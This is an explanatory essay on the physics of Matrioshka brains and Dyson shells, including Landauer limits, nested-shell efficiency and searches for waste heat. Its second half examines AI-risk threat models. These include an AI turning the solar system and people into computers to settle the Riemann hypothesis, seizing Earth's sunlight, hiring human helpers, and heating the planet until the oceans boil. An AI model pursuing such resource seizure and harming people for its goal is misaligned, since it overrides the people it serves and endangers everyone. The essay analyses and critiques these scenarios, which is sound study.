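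Suppose that a single shell at temperature T surrounds a star with power L and surface temperature T*. The most bits it can erase per second is

r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*).

The middle term is Landauer's bound applied to the star's whole output. The factor of 4/3 arises because thermal radiation carries more entropy than the same amount of conducted heat. Wright explains this by imagining a radiator that warms up from near absolute zero. The first watts leave while it is still cold and carry a lot of entropy per joule, and only the last watts leave at temperature T. Adding up their entropy gives (4/3)L/T per second. The average energy per erasure is then three quarters of kT ln 2. This doesn't break Landauer's bound, because some of the heat in effect leaves at a temperature below that of the surface.

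The term in brackets is the Carnot efficiency, the largest fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work between the temperatures T* and T. Starlight carries entropy into the shell at a rate of (4/3)L/T*. The shell has to get rid of this entropy too, so it can shed less entropy from its own erasures.

For the Sun, L is 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts and T* is 5,772 K. A shell at 1 au has a Carnot efficiency of 93% and can erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. Bradbury's 30% for a single layer is therefore closer to the efficiency of an ordinary solar cell than to the physical limit.

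Earlier estimates were close to this. *Dyson Spheres*, which left out the 4/3, gave about 10⁴⁷ logical operations per second. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, found about 10⁴⁷ irreversible bit operations for a 290 K shell that captures 90% of the Sun's energy. All three calculations divide the Sun's output by Landauer's bound, so similar results are expected.

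A larger shell can compute more because it extracts slightly more work from the starlight and, being colder, uses less energy per erasure. At 16 au the temperature is 98 K and the maximum is 5.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second. This is about four times the maximum at 1 au, with 256 times the shell area. For large shells, doubling the mass raises the maximum by only about 19%.

Bradbury's design would put the 1 au shell inside the 16 au shell. The inner shell still erases 1.26 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. The outer shell receives the same power as before, but as radiation at 394 K instead of sunlight at 5,772 K. Its Carnot efficiency falls from 98% to 75%, and its maximum erasure rate falls to 4.07 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. Together, the two shells can erase 5.33 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second, exactly as many as the outer shell could alone.

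The same thing happens at any pair of temperatures. Apart from a common factor, the inner shell's rate is 1/T₁ − 1/T* and the outer shell's is 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The 1/T₁ terms cancel in the sum, which leaves 1/T₂ − 1/T*, the rate for a single shell at T₂. With more shells, the other intermediate temperatures cancel in the same way.

Nesting shells reduces the amount of computation when the engines are less than perfect. In a common model, a heat engine delivering its maximum power has an efficiency of 1 − √(T/T*) instead of 1 − T/T*. With that efficiency, the 16 au shell alone could erase 4.7 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second, but the nested pair could erase only 3.7 × 10⁴⁷, because each extra engine adds losses. Wright concluded that a builder interested in computing at Landauer's bound should build only one outer shell, which avoids the work of maintaining the others.

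His analysis leaves out latency, though, which is lower on inner shells. Light takes 17 minutes to cross the 1 au shell and over four hours to cross the one at 16 au. In the ideal case, the nested pair does about a quarter of its erasing on the smaller shell, where signals arrive much sooner, without reducing the total. Bradbury had this in mind when he wrote that the layers would communicate mostly inwards. Inner shells therefore help with problems that need fast communication, but they do not make the brain as a whole more powerful.

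### When nesting helps

All this assumes that the energy an operation takes is proportional to the computer's temperature. If an operation takes the same energy at any temperature, the amount of computation depends on how much work the shells can extract, and nested shells can extract more than a single shell.

Wright's example has five shells, at the temperatures in the table above, around a star at 6,000 K. The innermost shell turns 83% of the star's output into work. The computers turn that work into heat, so the full output reaches the next shell, which can turn 70% of it into work again. The remaining three convert 67%, 70% and 67%. The total work is about 3.56 times the star's output, while a single shell at 10 K could not exceed that output. An unlimited number of shells between 1,000 K and 10 K would bring the total to 5.4. Energy is still conserved, because the same joules do work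 several times at successively lower temperatures.

Most of the gain comes from the three hottest shells, which together give 2.2 times the star's output. At one centimetre thick, they would take about 240 Earth masses of material. Adding the other two shells would take ten thousand times as much.

Bradbury's computers seem to belong to this case. He had in mind the rod logic of K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who designed mechanical computers with sliding rods a few atoms wide. If a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, as Takahashi estimates, the thought capacity Bradbury claims for a Matrioshka brain is at most about 6 × 10⁴¹ calculations per second. Dividing the Sun's output by this rate gives at least 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per calculation. Even if every calculation erases ten bits, this is more than 20,000 times Landauer's bound at 300 K.

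The gain from nesting, however, depends on how the energy per operation changes with temperature. According to Bradbury, Drexler's computers are reversible, so they lose energy to friction rather than erasure. If friction uses the same energy per operation in every layer, nesting helps as much as Wright's example suggests. If that energy falls in proportion to temperature, nesting gains nothing, and if it falls faster, nesting makes things worse. Friction between such small parts comes partly from the vibration of their atoms, which weakens in the cold, so the true gain is probably smaller than 3.56. Bradbury also planned to use different kinds of computer in different layers, and he gave no energy per operation for most of them.

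Even the full gain is small compared with what better computers would bring. Builders whose computers run at 20,000 times Landauer's bound could get more from a fourfold improvement in hardware than from five shells, without needing millions of Earth masses. A Matrioshka brain therefore makes most sense for builders who can take planets apart but can no longer improve their computers, even though these are still far from the bound.

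Bradbury himself allowed that small, hot brains might be better for throughput. In *Hot computers*, Bradbury (2000) wrote that a rod-logic computer made of titanium carbide or hafnium carbide "would really crank". These materials have very high melting points, so the machine would need fewer cooling channels and its processors could be closer together, which would shorten signal delays. It might work properly only once it had warmed up to 3,000 or 4,000 K, with liquid beryllium or tungsten as the coolant. He had not checked whether the rods would still slide at that temperature, and said someone would have to simulate it.

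By Wright's formula, hotter shells are also better when material is scarce. A shell at 3,000 K has about 1/3,400 of the area of one at 1 au but can erase 1/15 as many bits per second, so each square metre erases more than 200 times as many. Wright found that a builder with only enough material for a few satellites could extract the most work by placing them about 1.6 stellar radii from the star's centre. A shell there would be at about 4,600 K, which would melt any known material, so in practice the satellites should go as close to the star as they can survive.

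### Searching for the waste heat

Bradbury suggested that some of the universe's dark matter might be Matrioshka brains too cold for astronomers to have noticed. Measurements of the early universe show that most dark matter is not made of atoms, so Matrioshka brains could account for only a small part of it. Each one would still give off as much power as its star, mostly in the infrared. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, concluded that nobody appears to have enclosed a whole galaxy in this way. Closer to home, Project Hephaistos, a search led from Uppsala University, examined about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years) and in 2024 named seven candidates for partial Dyson spheres. All were red dwarfs with more infrared light than expected, and Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found them otherwise ordinary. The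 excess increasingly looks like light from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos*, traced the radio signal near candidate G to one such galaxy. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, found clear contamination in B and C but no obvious sign of it in D. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), also in *Project Hephaistos*, then used the James Webb Space Telescope to show that the excess in both D and E comes from a galaxy about one arcsecond away from the star. Since the archival data missed the contamination in D, they cannot rule it out for the remaining candidates. These results provide little evidence about finished Matrioshka brains, because the search began with stars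 that are visible in ordinary light, which a complete shell would hide. It also used wavelengths only up to 22 micrometres, while an outer layer at 30 K would shine most brightly at about 100.

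## How the ideas are used in arguments about AI risk

Astronomers have found no Matrioshka brain, but writers on AI risk use the physics of large computers to work out what an advanced AI might do with the Earth and the rest of the solar system. Much of their vocabulary reached them through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who posted to the Extropians mailing list as a teenager and later helped found an AI safety research institute.

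Yudkowsky took physical limits lightly in his early posts. In *>H: Jupiter brain substrate* (1999), he suggested building a Jupiter brain from "monopolium", an imaginary material 10²⁵ times as dense as water. He guessed that at that density Jupiter's mass would fit into a ball about a metre wide. That is roughly the right size, but anything with Jupiter's mass becomes a black hole if its diameter falls below 5.6 metres. He left readers who knew more physics to work out the brain's heat output and how long a thought would take to cross it.

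A month later, in *Re: TECH: Fractal Tardis Brains*, he objected to calling anything a "physical limit" once someone had published a way around it. He accepted that no vehicle would accelerate past the speed of light, but thought a traveller might warp space instead. He also believed the laws of nature are "stuff" and that anything real can be modified.

By 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a physical limit part of the definition of computronium. His *Creating Friendly AI* discussed how to design an AI that would benefit the world, and its glossary introduced the word to readers who worried that an AI might not. In December he posted a fuller entry to the Extropians list, in *Re: TRANSHUMANIST DEFINITIONS; input please*, which required "the maximum physically achievable efficiency" and joked that a true Extropian would consider this the natural state of matter. The same post defines "grey goo"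 as nanotechnology that copies itself out of control and might consume all life on Earth within weeks. Extropians had mostly hoped to convert matter into computers for their own use, but writers on AI risk asked what would happen if an AI did so for its own purposes.

### An AI that turns the solar system into computers

The best-known example is an AI whose final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. To do so, the AI turns the solar system into computronium, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. All the harm comes from building this hardware, since the answer itself is harmless. Writers usually credit the example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014).

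This outcome follows only if more computing helps the AI achieve its goal, the conversion is physically possible, the AI has the means to carry it out, and nothing in its goals or surroundings stops it.

Bostrom argues that the AI would have reason to keep building computers even after answering a mathematical question, because a sensible reasoner is never completely certain. There is always a tiny chance that the proof contains a mistake or that the AI's memory of it is false. More computers would reduce that chance slightly, and an AI with no other goal has no better use for the matter. Bostrom also thinks it would be unsafe to let the AI accept any plan with a 95% chance of success, because the first such plan it considers might be the one that uses all the available matter.

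Bostrom's reply assumes an AI that maximises one goal and sees no drawback to using more matter. If the AI gave even modest weight to leaving things as they are, the gain from yet another check would soon be too small to justify dismantling a planet. Bostrom makes an exception for AIs whose goals penalise very wide effects on the world. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) consider an AI with a huge mixture of preferences. They argue that at least one is likely to be open-ended, so that another gram of matter or joule of energy would always satisfy it a little better. This is more realistic than a single goal, but it shows only that the AI would have some use for more matter, not how much it would give up to get it.

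The Riemann hypothesis is no longer open. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

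The proof didn't require taking a planet apart, but the argument never depended on how much computing the proof would need. The argument is about what an AI would do if it had such a goal, the power to pursue it and no reason to hold back, and many other goals would illustrate this equally well. Some of the doubt Bostrom described remains, since Williams notes that the proof could still be wrong if every checking program had an unnoticed bug. But an AI evidently doesn't need the solar system to find the answer, so the example now depends only on the remaining doubt and is less persuasive than it was in 2014.

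The earlier physical objections to particular designs are valid. In an online supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use "Matrioshka brain" and "Jupiter brain" as two names for a computer powered by a star, although no planet-sized body could shed the heat from that much power. These objections don't make the Earth safe, because an AI could do the same damage with mediocre computers and ordinary solar panels.

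But the conversion would take time. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that self-replicating machines could turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm in 31 years, moving most of the material in the last four. Their plan needs no new physics, but it relies on machines that can copy themselves from raw rock, which nobody has built. It also assumes that each round of mining, processing and launching takes five years.

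An AI would also need a way to act outside its computers. Bostrom thought one compliant human helper might be enough at first. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Truth Terminal, an AI account on the social network X that asked for money and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Hiring people is therefore easy, but both books then rely on molecular factories that nobody knows how to make. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares concede these technologies are speculative "in a sense", but defend them as their best guess at what physics allows.

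The Riemann proof is some evidence about AI's abilities. According to Williams, Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reported that some people wondered if superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) had begun to arrive. Williams also considers the possibility that the skill is mostly limited to abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Building factories against human opposition is a very different task from finding a proof. Bostrom's scenario also requires one AI to be so far ahead that neither people nor rival AIs can stop it.

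In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that the Earth's small share of the solar system's resources is no reason to expect a powerful AI to leave it alone. The Earth has only about 0.2% of the planets' mass, and he calculates that it receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. He compares a request for that share of sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse to give.

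A swarm at Mercury's distance would have to give up a larger share of the Sun's light than Yudkowsky's figure, because the Sun is a disc in the Earth's sky and the Earth moves around it. To leave the disc permanently unobstructed, the collectors would have to avoid a ring covering about 0.7% of the swarm's area, though a second layer beyond the Earth could catch most of the light that got through. Neither figure settles whether an AI would spare the Earth, because rich people do give money to things they care about. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that cared about leaving the Earth alone could do so, but they think it very unlikely to care by accident. The dispute is then about whether developers can make an AI care, which doesn't depend on the physics of computers.

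### How much computing is at stake

Bostrom also uses computronium to estimate how much humanity could lose. He starts with the 10⁴⁷ operations per second that a Dyson sphere around one star could power, and multiplies that by the number of stars that spacecraft could reach before the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of reach.

| Quantity | Bostrom's figure |
|---|---|
| Operations per second around one star | 10⁴⁷ |
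| Stars within reach at 99% of the speed of light | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations per second around all of them | about 10⁶⁷ |
| Seconds for which a typical star shines | about 10¹⁸ |
| Operations in total | at least 10⁸⁵ |
| Operations to simulate a human brain for 100 years | about 10²⁷ |
| Simulated human lives | at least 10⁵⁸ |

Without simulated people, he gets about 10³⁵ lives on habitable planets, or 10⁴³ in artificial space settlements. Simulating people on computronium therefore raises the larger estimate by a factor of 10¹⁵.

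The result is so large that it would remain enormous even with much worse engineering. Computers 3,500 times less efficient than Landauer's bound, like the 2017 chips in Takahashi's paper, would still allow more than 10⁵⁴ lives. Spacecraft travelling at half the speed of light would reach about a thirtieth as many stars. The count depends far more on whether simulated brains have any experiences, and falls back to 10⁴³ if they have none. Bostrom also assumes that no aliens have claimed the stars first.

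He calls his total a lower bound, partly because later computers could run in a colder universe. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) estimated how much more computation waiting might allow. The background radiation of space is now at 2.7 K, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum near 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Since Landauer's bound is proportional to temperature, a joule saved until then would allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. Reversible computers would benefit too, because they still have to erase bits when they correct errors or clear new memory. They suggested that this might be why nobody has seen any aliens, since old civilisations may have collected their raw materials long ago and become dormant until the universe cools.

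Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that a computer need not send its entropy into the background radiation at all. Suppose a civilisation owns one hot body and one cold body. It can run an engine between them, use the work to erase bits and put the resulting entropy into the cold body. It can continue until both bodies reach the same temperature, by which time it will have erased at most

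(S_max − S)/(k ln 2) bits,

where S is the total entropy of the two bodies at the start and S_max is their total entropy at the end. The temperature of space does not enter into this formula, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting. Hanson had used similar reasoning in 1997 against Wei Dai's black-hole refrigerators.

Waiting becomes worthwhile only when all the matter within a civilisation's reach has settled to one temperature, leaving the temperature difference between that matter and the sky as the only source of work. The civilisation would get the full benefit of the sky's cooling if it waited for the lowest temperature, but almost no extra work if it used the difference continuously as the sky cooled. Even with all its matter at one temperature, it could avoid waiting by trapping background radiation in insulated containers and putting entropy in them, as long as it had unclaimed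 matter to build them from.

The reply by Bennett and colleagues is right about the thermodynamics, and Sandberg confirmed that it summarised the original argument fairly. They caution that their model leaves out some features of the real universe, such as the limited amount of radiation that any civilisation could reach. By their reasoning, a Matrioshka brain is wasteful because it releases its entropy into space at today's temperature and can't take it back.

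The dispute changes little for AI risk. On either account, a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should take control of matter early, so an AI that delayed its computing would be no safer for people who live on that matter. In Sandberg and colleagues' version, the civilisation expands first and then goes dormant. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a cooling universe is an additional reason to take control of matter, even matter that is otherwise useless.

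### Waste heat on Earth

An AI could also kill people with waste heat before it had converted much matter. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that energy production on Earth is limited by how fast the planet can radiate heat, not by fuel, since the oceans hold plenty of hydrogen for fusion. A hotter planet radiates more, so they expect a superintelligence to let the Earth warm to the highest temperature its factories can tolerate, which they put at a few hundred degrees at least. In the book's fictional scenario, fusion plants double in number every hour or every day, and the oceans boil away as coolant. Computing is only one of the industries that produce the heat.

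The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount, which gives it a radiating temperature of 255 K. Machines using that much power at 300 K could erase about 4 × 10³⁷ bits per second at the Landauer limit. Their heat would double the amount the planet has to radiate, and by the Stefan–Boltzmann law its radiating temperature would rise by about 19% (a factor of 2^(1/4)), to 303 K. The ground would be hotter still, because the greenhouse effect already keeps it about 33 K warmer than the radiating temperature and the extra water vapour in warmer air would trap more heat.

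Human civilisation uses about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts, so it would take nearly 13 doublings to reach this level. These would take about 13 hours or 13 days if energy use doubled every hour or every day, as in the book, but about four centuries if it grew by 2.3% a year. The danger therefore depends on either self-replicating factories or centuries of growth that people would have time to notice. Serious warming would begin earlier, since 1% of the added heat would raise Earth's radiating temperature by 0.6 K.

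Boiling the oceans is a much larger task, requiring about 4 × 10²⁷ joules. At 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, the rate at which the Earth absorbs sunlight, this would take roughly a thousand years even if all the heat went into the water. To do it in one year, the factories would have to release about a thousand times that much power. People would die long before the oceans were gone. Heat equal to the absorbed sunlight, if it went into the top 70 metres of the sea, would at first warm that layer by about one degree every ten days.

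An AI confined to the Earth would have another reason to run hot, because a radiator of fixed area allows more erasures at a higher temperature. The scenario also includes reversible quantum computers that are colder inside than space, but cooling them would not reduce the total energy needed for each erasure while the planet around them stayed hot.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) applies a similar worry to the current growth of AI. It treats waste heat as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computing, which is too strong a claim because more efficient chips and slower reversible circuits can do the same work with less heat.

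Moving computers into orbit would keep their heat away from the Earth, but they would still need radiators. A one-gigawatt data centre at 300 K would need a flat radiator panel of about 1.1 square kilometres with both faces towards cold space, as well as pumps and coolant. Solar panels with 30% efficiency would have to cover more than twice that area to power it. Radiators add weight and cost to orbital computing, but they don't rule it out.

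### Would a fast AI stay small?

Some people are reassured by latency, the delay as signals travel between a computer's parts. An AI that wanted to think quickly would keep its parts close together, like Keith Henson's software people in their 300-metre sphere, so on this view it would have little reason to build a planet-sized brain.

Latency limits the size of a single fast mind, but not the number of such minds an AI might build. Sandberg's quantum-dot sphere, with a radius of 1 km, gives off 1.25 trillion watts at full speed, about 7% of human energy use. About 96,000 of these spheres would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. An AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis could use all of them at once, because a search for a proof splits easily into independent parts.

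*On Eating the Sun* argues that competition would also give agents a reason to turn the Sun into machines, because when several compete without coordination, those with more machines have the advantage. Latency could reduce the risk if an AI wanted only one fast train of thought, because a second planet would add almost nothing to it. Latency could also make a widely spread AI harder to keep unified, since its parts would wait hours or years for one another's messages. Bostrom expects error-correcting codes to keep the goals of distant copies the same. If the codes failed, the copies might become rivals, with the same reason to gather matter.

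Sandberg told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that all of humanity could run as software on computers powered by solar panels covering part of the Sahara. He doubted that such a small future would last, because sooner or later somebody would want to explore space.
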